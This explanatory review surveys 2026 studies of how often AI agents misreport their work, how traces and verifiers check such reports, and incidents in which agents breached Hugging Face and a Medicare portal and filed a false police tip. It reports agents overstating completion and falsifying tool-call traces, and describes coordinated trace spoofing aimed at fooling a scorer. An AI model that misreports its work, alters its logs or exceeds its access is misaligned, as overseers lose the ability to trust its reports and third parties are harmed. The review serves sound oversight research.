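Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. That is right for an agent that has left a gap, but subagents still help a user who doesn't know whether there is one. Misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. By the same calculation as above, at most 55% of claims were true without subagents, compared with at most 81% with them.

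The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% may also come partly from which reviews stayed incomplete. Claude Opus 5 left only six incomplete when it had to delegate, and its reports on five of those six were misleading. A main agent may also not know what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to the user without verifying them. The user gets a false report whether or not the main agent knows, but if it is repeating a subagent's error, training it to be honest about its own actions might not help.

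### Reports from real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines how often reports go wrong in ordinary use, which an artificial test can't show. Yang, He and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and their agents. They took at most one report from each session and kept the 435 that were clearly reports of work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second checked the verdicts. They counted a claim as "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

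Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. Yang and colleagues also built a program to detect unfaithful claims and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports. Its reported accuracy scores imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. With an average of just under six tested claims per report, about three quarters of the reports would have contained at least one unfaithful claim if these had fallen at random. The actual share was about half that, so unfaithful claims seem to cluster in certain reports. A developer who finds one therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report's claims.

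To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases, in which a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then conceded. They sorted 339 of these claims:

| Kind of error | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to a different repository from the one the task required |
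| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without having isolated it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. In 110 claims in the largest group, the agent overstated how much of the job was complete. In 71, it promised that the software would work under conditions the software didn't handle, and in 56, it treated an edit or a partial test as proof that the whole thing worked. Sometimes the agent had also done real work. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it reported "Done".

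These disputed claims give only limited support to the view that checking the result is enough, because they include only claims that a developer noticed and challenged. Most were about the state of the software, and a look at the right repository would have exposed the first example at once. Only 13 of the 339 were about whether or when the agent had taken some action. But developers are more likely to notice that software still crashes than that the agent never opened a file. The false claims in OverclaimBench were all of this less noticeable kind, so exercise claims are probably more common among false reports than 13 in 339.

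### What a false report costs

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 disputes to their end. After a developer's challenge, the average case took 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median was 5.57 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the developers' own reading and typing. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions.

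The false report did not cause all of this, since much of the agent's time went into finishing or repairing work that would have remained after an honest report too. But the figures cover only disputes that arose. If nobody noticed that a fix was missing, whoever later relied on it bore the consequences, and no record of the session would show them.

The sessions came from developers who worked on public projects and had agreed to publish their logs, so companies with stricter review might see different rates. Yang and colleagues also included reports with unresolved claims in their total of 435, so the share with an unfaithful claim could be higher than 37%.

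### Agents that build other agents

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a longer and harder job: to build an agent from a written requirement, add features to an existing agent, or improve an existing agent's score. The coding agents could test their work on a few practice cases before handing it in. In the jobs to build an agent or improve a score, 61 runs ended with a final report. Wang and colleagues compared each report with the coding agent's recorded actions, its finished files and the feedback it had received.

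| The builder's report | Reports | Contradicted by the builder's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

In four of the nine false reports, the builder vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the program it handed over differed from every version it had run. These are failures of binding, because the tests were real but had been run on other versions. In another case, Qwen3.6 ignored the feedback and described the agent it had built as complete and validated, one round after a judge had given that agent 5 points out of 100 on both practice cases.

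The other 31 claims of completion may still have been wrong about the finished agent. Wang and colleagues didn't count it against a report if the agent later failed on new cases. Most agents did badly, and the 50 runs that built one from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100.

Builders had added features to 33 existing agents, and 13 of the finished agents also misreported their work, claiming an outcome in at least one test that their own logs or saved files contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once when it hadn't applied it to the local files at all.

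### Failures that the agent can see

A much smaller test suggests that agents admit some kinds of failure far more readily than others. One person ran two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, on four simple web browser tasks, 20 times per model on each task. After every run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the agent had not been shown.

In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed the task but reported success. In five others it ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion. It never reported a failure. The rate of false claims varied widely between tasks. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time, so all 40 of their claims of success were true. On a task with controls that appear and disappear, 39 of 40 claims were false.

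The tester then interfered with the login task by ending the session halfway through, which brought back the login page. Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. It seems the model could recognise a failure when the page displayed it, and in the other runs either didn't notice or didn't mention what was wrong. The result comes from one model, one task and one tester, and nobody else has repeated it. If it holds more widely, software that displays errors prominently would make agents' reports more honest without any change to the agents.

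### What the percentages count

The main figures look like rival estimates of one quantity, but each has its own denominator and its own test of falsehood:

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a false claim of full coverage or no mention of the gap | 622 of 774 (80%) |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews with a false claim of full coverage | 409 of 1,140 (36%) |
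| Yang and colleagues | Real reports with at least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Claims of completion that the builder's own records contradict | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| The browser test | Runs that failed although the agent reported success | 91 of 160 (57%) |

The 36% and the 37% are close only by coincidence. The study of coding sessions uses two rules that the other studies do not. It counts a report as unfaithful if any claim in it is unfaithful, so longer reports have more chances to fail. It also counts a claim that goes beyond the evidence as unfaithful, even if the claim is true.

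The studies also differ in what a report must match to count as true. In an earlier part of the browser project, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, often logged in, then clicked the link that logged it out, and reported a successful login. The report was false by the browser test's standard because the model was logged out at the end, but a check of the trace would confirm that it had logged in.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviour found in coding. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8 as much less likely than any previous model to fail to report flawed code. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card for Claude Fable 5, the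 model gave dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

That would be a very large improvement. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. Both figures can be right, since an agent may honestly describe the code it wrote and still exaggerate how many files it read. Progress on one kind of honesty also doesn't guarantee progress on other kinds. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A low rate in a system card is therefore encouraging evidence about the behaviour the developer tested, but a user whose agent reviews files needs a test of file reviews.

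### Whether admissions deserve more trust

In *AgentSWE*, the builders' records contradicted 9 of 40 claims of completion and none of 21 admissions. If the nine false reports had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance that none would be an admission is about 1.6%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But with only 21 admissions, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

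Training also gives a reason to expect agents' reports of failure to be more reliable than their reports of success. It usually rewards success, or the appearance of it, so an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure. For the same reason, people more readily believe a contractor who admits a mistake than one who reports that everything went well.

OverclaimBench can't settle the matter, because the judge sorted only the incomplete runs. Every admission it counted was therefore correct that the work was incomplete, and an agent that had opened every file but wrongly reported a gap would not appear in the figures. Some admissions were also accurate in their details. After one proof review, Claude Opus 5 named the unread proofs as the main gap and reported that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, all of which it had opened.

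An admission deserves less trust when the agent has something to gain from it. An agent that would rather not do a task, or that expects trouble if it scores too well, may report a failure it could have avoided. Admissions are credible partly because they go against the agent's interest, and confession training could weaken this reason to trust them by rewarding admissions, unless the grader also penalises false ones. Agents may also concede too easily when a user accuses them. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had conceded under challenge, and for 56 of them the records weren't enough to determine what had happened. Those concessions may all have been correct, but the agent's agreement was the main evidence for them.

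An admission is evidence of a gap between what the agent reported and what it did, but it can also be incomplete, so the gap may be larger than the agent admits.

The larger problem is that agents in OverclaimBench admitted only 19.6% of their incomplete reviews. Even if every admission were true, only 366 of the 988 reports without an admission (37%) would come from complete reviews. Before reading a report, a user could already have put the chance of a complete review at 32%.

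## Whether a complete record shows that the work was done

Most of the rates in the last section came from comparing an agent's report with a record of its run. Even a perfect record settles only some questions about the work. Suppose a user has a complete and genuine trace of Tuesday's review of the 40 files. How much it shows about file 12 depends on which claim the user cares about:

| Claim | What could settle it |
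|---|---|
| The agent opened file 12 | The trace, which lists every tool call |
| The text of file 12 reached the model | The trace, which contains the model's inputs |
| The text affected the agent's report | An experiment that changes the file and runs the agent again |
| The agent reviewed file 12 with care | No agreed test |

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and the sentence "I reviewed file 12" could mean any of them.

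### From opening a file to using it

A tool can run without its full output reaching the model. In one coding session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, but filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". It got back "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print that line alongside error messages. The trace contained both the filter and the single line that came through it.

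The verifier also has to check what was in the model's context when it wrote the report. In a long run, the agent's software often replaces earlier text with a summary to save space. File 12 may have been in the context early in the run but replaced by a summary before the model wrote the report.

Even text that reaches the model may not affect what the agent does. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. In another 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it.

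All of these runs had failed, so they don't show how often agents in general ignore what they read. An AI model annotated the traces, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample. The 41 silent cases don't prove that the text had no effect, since a model can take account of something without mentioning it. They show only that any effect was too weak to correct the error.

There is good evidence that agents reviewing files usually use the text that reaches the model. In OverclaimBench, agents reported most of the planted defects whose lines had reached the model, and almost none of the others. That difference is hard to explain unless the agents used those lines. But it is an average over many runs, so it doesn't establish whether an agent used a particular file in a particular run, which is what a user asking about that file wants to know.

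### Changing the file and running again

To find out whether file 12 affected the report, a tester can change the file and see whether the report changes. Agents' output varies from run to run, so one comparison isn't enough. Suppose file 12 contains a fault, and the tester runs the agent five times with the fault and five times with it repaired. The agent reports the fault in all of the runs that contain it and in none of the others. If the contents of file 12 made no difference, the five reports of a fault could equally well have fallen in any five of the ten runs, so the chance of this result would be:

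1 / C(10, 5) = 1/252 ≈ 0.4%

Only two of the 40 files have a fault the tester can repair. The other 38 are clean, and swapping one clean file for another should leave the report unchanged even if the agent studied every line. To test whether the agent reviewed a clean file, the tester has to add a fault that a good review would mention. Rewording a comment isn't enough, because a good reviewer might rightly ignore the change.

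Duplicate evidence can also hide a file's effect on the agent's report. Suppose files 12 and 31 contain the same faulty function, and the agent learned of the problem from file 12. If the tester repairs only file 12, the agent can still report the problem from file 31, so file 12 will seem not to have mattered.

New runs show what the agent tends to do with file 12, which is a claim about capability. With a complete trace, a tester can get closer to what happened on Tuesday by restoring the run to the moment before file 12's text arrived, substituting an altered version, and letting the model continue. If the tester also has the original random seed and can reproduce Tuesday's report exactly, any difference in the continued run must come from the change to the file. The tester needs the same model and a copy of the project as it was on Tuesday, in case the agent opens more files.

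Without such an experiment, a claim about cause and effect is still a judgement. Wang and colleagues judged from the traces that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs. They acknowledge that nobody has rerun the agents with such a reader.

### How well a program can read a trace

Few users have time to read hundreds of steps, so another program often reads the trace. One such program, FaithDetector, was built by Yang and colleagues to detect unfaithful claims and uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives an agent's report and the conversation and tool records that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving the evidence and a reason. It also uses a list of common errors drawn from earlier disputes, such as citing a test result that belongs to a different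 version of the code.

Yang and colleagues withheld everything that happened after the report, including the developer's complaints, the agent's admissions and the later results of the work. Any of these could have revealed the answer. The baseline was the same model, given the same records and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

They ran both on 419 reports from real coding sessions. Precision is the share of a program's accusations that were right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it caught. The F1 score combines them:

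F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The test had about 480 unfaithful claims, so at these rates FaithDetector missed about 63 and raised about 42 false alarms. The baseline missed about 193 and raised about 78. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from the method, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the list of errors.

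FaithDetector caught one agent that claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when the code used a "Load more" button. In one of its false alarms, it flagged a report that the command npm install had created a file called package-lock.json. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the report because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, but the human annotators accepted the inference. FaithDetector and the annotators had the same records but differed on how much those records established.

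The 93.06% covers only claims that the annotators could settle from the records. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. If trainers rewarded agents for satisfying FaithDetector, the agents might learn to exploit the cases it gets wrong.

### Comparing the trace with the final state

A claim such as "I saved the report" has two possible sources of evidence: the trace, which shows what the agent did, and the final state of the files and databases. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a checker called Sauron that searches both. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. Sauron then works through a list of criteria, one of which is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data:

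1. An investigating model looks up the total in the saved report ($1,147) and the figure in the account data that the agent retrieved ($1,832.48).
2. It proposes a claim about each figure and cites the exact place where it found it.
3. A separate step fetches the cited source and checks the claim against it. Simple values need only a mechanical comparison. For anything that needs interpretation, a model sees the claim and the source but not the investigator's reasoning.
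4. A final step accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the agent fails the criterion.

Sauron requires evidence that covers the whole set when a criterion contains the word "all" or "every". It also doesn't treat an empty search as proof that something never happened, because the search may have covered only part of the trace.

To test it, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty version and one clean version. A checker's score is:

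score = share of faulty runs flagged − share of clean runs flagged

A perfect checker scores 1, and a checker that can't tell the two versions apart scores about 0. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Two rival checkers, Gandalf and Autorubric, normally don't see the trace, so Sanayei and colleagues also ran versions that received all of it:

| Checker | Evidence available | All faults | Agent's claim conflicts with the state | Agent's action changed nothing |
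|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Trace and state | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.09 | | |
| Gandalf with trace | Trace and state | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric | Final response | −0.17 | | |
| Autorubric with trace | Final response and trace | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.20 |

The trace helped both rivals a lot overall, but they still did badly when the fault was a conflict between the trace and the state. Autorubric couldn't inspect the state, so it couldn't compare the trace with it. Gandalf could inspect both and still scored below zero, so access to both sources isn't enough if the checker never compares them.

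Overlooking the conflict would explain a score near zero better than −0.94, because a checker that missed it would treat both versions alike. To score −0.94, Autorubric must have flagged at least 94% of the clean runs and at most 6% of the faulty ones, so something in these cases probably led it to the wrong answer.

In the Sauron results, access to the trace still mattered more than the extra checking. On a smaller set of criteria, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when Sanayei and colleagues removed the trace, and by only 0.03 when they switched off claim checking.

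The artificial faults may also have been easier to find than real ones. On TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces with errors that agents made on their own, Sauron located on average 73% of the marked errors in one group of tasks and 43% in the other. It identified both the location and the type of error for 44% and 10%, respectively. Checking whether an agent read file 12 is easier than finding every mistake in a run, because the verifier has a specific action to look for. But reading a file usually doesn't change the final state, so the verifier would have only the trace as evidence.

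### Fields the agent can write

A complete trace also contains statements by the agent, and a program can wrongly count these as independent evidence. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) proposes a strict rule that automatic checks may use only fields that the surrounding software produces and the agent can't write.

The main example is a rule that forbids an agent handling credit from setting a field called customer_consent_logged to "true" without the customer's explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent fills it in, so a value of "true" shows only that the agent recorded consent, not that the customer gave it. A field called files_reviewed with the value 40 would have the same problem, but a list of file requests from the server would not, because the agent doesn't write that list.

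The rule also depends on someone deciding which requirements a program can check. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Rhodes asked four AI models to sort 832 such requirements by whether a fixed procedure could settle them or they needed judgement. Agreement was measured by kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on requirements from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance.

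No model was reliably cautious about which requirements a program could settle. Of the requirements that needed judgement, GPT-4o wrongly classified 1% in the legal texts and 71% in the credit agent's rules as ones a program could settle. All four models tended to make this mistake on the credit agent's rules, perhaps because those rules name fields and so look mechanical. The mistake is dangerous because a system that makes it won't ask a person to decide. However, the 71% comes from only 24 rules, and AI models supplied the reference labels for the legal texts. In a smaller set of 53 rules that a person sorted, the models disagreed to a similar degree.

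Rhodes then applied an intervention test to the automatic checks. To pass, a check had to read only permitted fields, change its verdict when someone changed one of those fields, and keep its verdict when someone only reworded the record. Checks for 20 of the credit agent's 73 rules passed, but three of those rules actually needed judgement. That is 85% precision, compared with 83% for simply accepting the 41 rules that all four models classified as checkable. The test therefore removed some errors but also many good checks. It also can't show that a check covers everything the rule requires. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the check that passed covered only one.

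### Agents that check their own work

A trace often shows an agent testing its own work before it reports success. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how accurate such tests are. They gave ten agents command-line tasks and found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They replayed the recorded commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official test to compare the agent's own verdict with the correct one.

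The agents checked their first solution in 99.53% of runs. When they reported an error, they were right 92.65% of the time. But they detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and when they reported no error, the solution was correct 51.52% of the time. These averages imply that roughly 31% of the first solutions were correct, so passing the check raised the chance that a solution was correct from about 31% to 52%.

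As with agents' reports, checks that found errors were more reliable than checks that found none. The checks were still useful, because the agents repaired about half of the errors they found. On average, the share of correct solutions rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the last. All ten agents ran in the same software, which may have encouraged them to check so often.

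An agent can produce a wrong solution and still leave a genuine record of tests that it wrote, ran and passed. That record is sound evidence for the claim "I tested it". The verifier can tell whether the tests were any good only by examining them or running better ones.

### Verifiers that share the worker's evidence

A separate verifier helps less if it starts from the worker's assumptions. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of cooperating agents, argues that a verifier with the worker's full history is easily anchored by those assumptions. It also warns that a verifier asked to solve the whole problem again can add a second set of errors. Its verifier receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim has to meet. This is a design argument rather than a measurement, but Sauron's similar check of each claim separately improved its results slightly.

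The narrower approach fails if the evidence comes from the agent being checked. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), two AI models of different strength checked an agent's attempt to recover a damaged database. Both approved it based on the database the agent had repaired. Elsewhere in the tests, the stronger model was better at finding evidence, but it was no better at recognizing that the evidence in this case was circular. Rhodes's rule about fields the agent can write would have excluded that evidence.

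*TeamBench* (2026) examined 384 cases in which a verifier accepted work that it should have rejected. In some, the verifier approved the work without opening the working agent's evidence, and in others it edited the work instead of judging it. The trace of such a run records an approval, and a user should ask, as with file 12, whether the verifier opened the evidence and whether the evidence affected the verdict.

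*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications, in which the working agent can't declare its own task complete. A separate verifier that shares none of the agent's reasoning examines fresh screenshots and requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, because the application may already have been in the desired state. This suits a task such as moving a meeting, but not one such as reading a file, which changes nothing on the screen.

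### Whether care is more than passing tests

Suppose a verifier confirms that every line of file 12 reached the model, and experiments show that faults in the file change the report. Some people would say that the agent has then reviewed the file, because "doing the work" can only mean passing a well-chosen set of checks. Employers judge human reviewers in much the same way, by what they catch, what they miss and how often they raise false alarms. If every possible change to the file would affect two reviews identically, a user gains nothing by learning that one of them was more careful.

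Results from Sauron give this view some support. Its judgments differed from the human annotators' on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of those differences were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. A good record is therefore usually enough to show whether a criterion was met, once people agree on what it means.

Others hold that care and understanding are real, but that the trace doesn't record them. A person can read a page aloud while thinking about lunch, and a recording might sound the same as attentive reading. An agent might also pass any fixed list of checks without understanding the code. If the list covers 20 kinds of fault, a program that searches for those 20 patterns will pass but miss any other kind.

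More detailed criteria don't necessarily solve this problem. When Rhodes gave the four models much fuller instructions, they became unanimous on 71 legal requirements that had previously divided them, but their shared answer was right only 57.7% of the time. That was better than the 49.3% a majority vote had achieved on the same 71. On the requirements where the models had agreed without the extra instructions, which were easier, they were right 88.8% of the time. The new agreement made the models look far more reliable than they were.

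People who define care by checks can reply that they can add a check for each new kind of fault. Care then means how the agent would respond to an open-ended range of changes, most of which nobody will ever make. This definition is reasonable, but it makes care a disposition, and an agent that usually reviews files carefully may still have skimmed file 12 on Tuesday.

Branches from the saved run can test how the agent was disposed at that moment. Suppose a tester restores the run 20 times just before file 12's text arrived, each time with a different fault in the file, and the agent reports 17 of them. Its estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%. If the user had put the chance of a fault in file 12 at 10%, then the fact that Tuesday's report found none lowers it to:

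(0.1 × 0.15) / (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9) ≈ 0.016

The calculation assumes that real faults resemble the planted ones and that the agent raises no false alarms. If the text had reached the model but had no effect on the report, the chance would have stayed at 10%.

For a user deciding whether to rely on file 12, this number is more useful than a verdict on whether the agent understood the file, so there is a strong practical case for defining the work by checks. The objection still applies to any fixed list, especially one the agent could learn, so the tester has to keep inventing new faults. Twenty branches for each of the 40 files would mean 800 partial reviews, and most testers could do this only for a few files chosen at random.

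## Who did what in disputed cases of 2026

In the disputes of 2026, the people who wanted to know what an agent had done rarely had the model or a saved copy of the run, so they usually couldn't plant faults and rerun it as testers can. They had to rely on whatever records survived, and the most useful ones usually belonged to the company that had run the agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them. It had no suspect when it went to law enforcement.

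OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the breach of Hugging Face's systems. It announced this the next day, five days after the breach was disclosed, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's evidence showed when the actions took place on its servers, but only OpenAI's records could link them to particular agents.

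OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

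The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and a set of about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' written reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow a job from the agent that assigned it to the agents that carried it out. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that went back to a single coordinator.

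This matching also showed that one agent's own account was wrong. The agent that posted the first message on the main board later wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but its message had prompted others to join in. If someone had asked that agent how the board began, it might have given a sincere but false answer.

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their traces were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much more precise claim. Even if they had traced all 100, the true share could be as low as 97%, at 95% confidence, and agents outside the set would then have written about 1,900 messages.

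The choice of traces also affected what the investigators could conclude. OpenAI first supplied about 285 traces, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set couldn't show how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later searched for any contact with the board and supplied another 1,196 traces, some of them duplicates. The investigators substantially revised their report as they received more data.

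### Traces that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the traces, or about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agents had gained control of part of the software that carried out their tool calls, so they could make the trace show one command while another ran.

Keeping a log outside an agent's reach doesn't prevent falsification if the agent can interfere with what the log records. In this case the damage seems to have been small. The agents' preparations were visible in the traces, and the falsified calls that the investigators found were obvious tests. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler falsification. They also saw agents try to delete earlier entries, and found no successful deletions but couldn't rule them out.

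The agents had similar trouble verifying each other's messages. After encountering fake messages and impersonation on the board, they developed a scheme for signing messages cryptographically.

### Why the agents attacked

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. But Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

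In ExploitGym, an agent has to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Within hours of the first message on the board, agents there had found another way to work out the flags, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their traces and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it.

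OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. It would be hard to explain why they went to so much effort from the scoring method alone, but their written reasoning showed that they mistakenly believed such a scorer was in use.

Reasoning can mislead, especially from agents that were falsifying other parts of their traces. But these agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone was logging it. The messages on the board fit the same explanation. More than 15% of one leading coordinator's assignments were about ways to alter traces, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when the attack revealed no connection to the benchmark's target programs.

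This is good evidence about the purpose of the joint effort, but not about each of the 700 agents. Some seem to have joined largely because they were inclined to help other agents, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

Many of the traces ran to millions of tokens, too many for three people to read in six days. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it might have lied to them. This is a bigger problem for their conclusions about motive than for their count of messages, which a simple program can check.

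They couldn't question the internal model behind the other 95% of the agents, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. They relied on OpenAI's statement that it had removed nothing from the traces, though they saw no sign of removals. They also don't know whether the agents would have managed to cheat. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

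The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had led to this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including a search for the training runs responsible, could take weeks or months.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian government didn't know about the access, whereas Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it.

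OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and press reports, gives the later dates. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got into the portal. The agency read the email the next day, alerted Australia's cybersecurity authority on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

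The government therefore learned of the access from OpenAI, which also gave the first account of how far it extended. OpenAI said its "review found no evidence of patient records being accessed". Investigators could check this independently of OpenAI only if the portal's server kept a full log of June's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's inquiry would also examine why its systems had missed the breach.

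### The false homicide tip

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model submitted the tip through a police website at 11:27 pm on 18 July, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The Philadelphia police had the tip, the main piece of evidence in their case, from the start but didn't know what it was. It had gone to spam and never reached detectives.

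Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the false homicide tip. The tip gave no name or contact details, and its wording could have come from a human witness. On 28 September, Anthropic discovered what had happened while reviewing its own test records. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

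The tip was a false claim about a past event. Anat Lior, a law professor, points out in PhillyVoice that the web page had no description of a suspect for anyone to match.

Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic concludes from the records that the model wrote the tip as sample content, not to mislead the police. This is plausible, because the instructions can explain the tip even if the model had no wish to deceive.

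This account is still Anthropic's interpretation of its own model's behavior. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), quotes the company's warning that a model's explanations can't reliably establish its motives. Anthropic had met a related difficulty in earlier incidents, when Claude broke into real systems during security tests. It reported in September that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A statement in a trace that a website is only part of a test may therefore reflect biased reasoning.

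A tester could give Claude Haiku 4.5 the same instructions on copies of many websites. If the model also invented entries for a recipe contest or a lost-property form, it would be more plausible that it was producing sample content on 18 July, but the original trace would still be the main evidence of what it did that day.

### Finding the act and reporting it

In all three incidents, the affected party needed the developer's records to learn whose agent was responsible:

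| Incident | What the affected party knew on its own | What identified the agent | Time from the act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in | OpenAI's records | 10 days |
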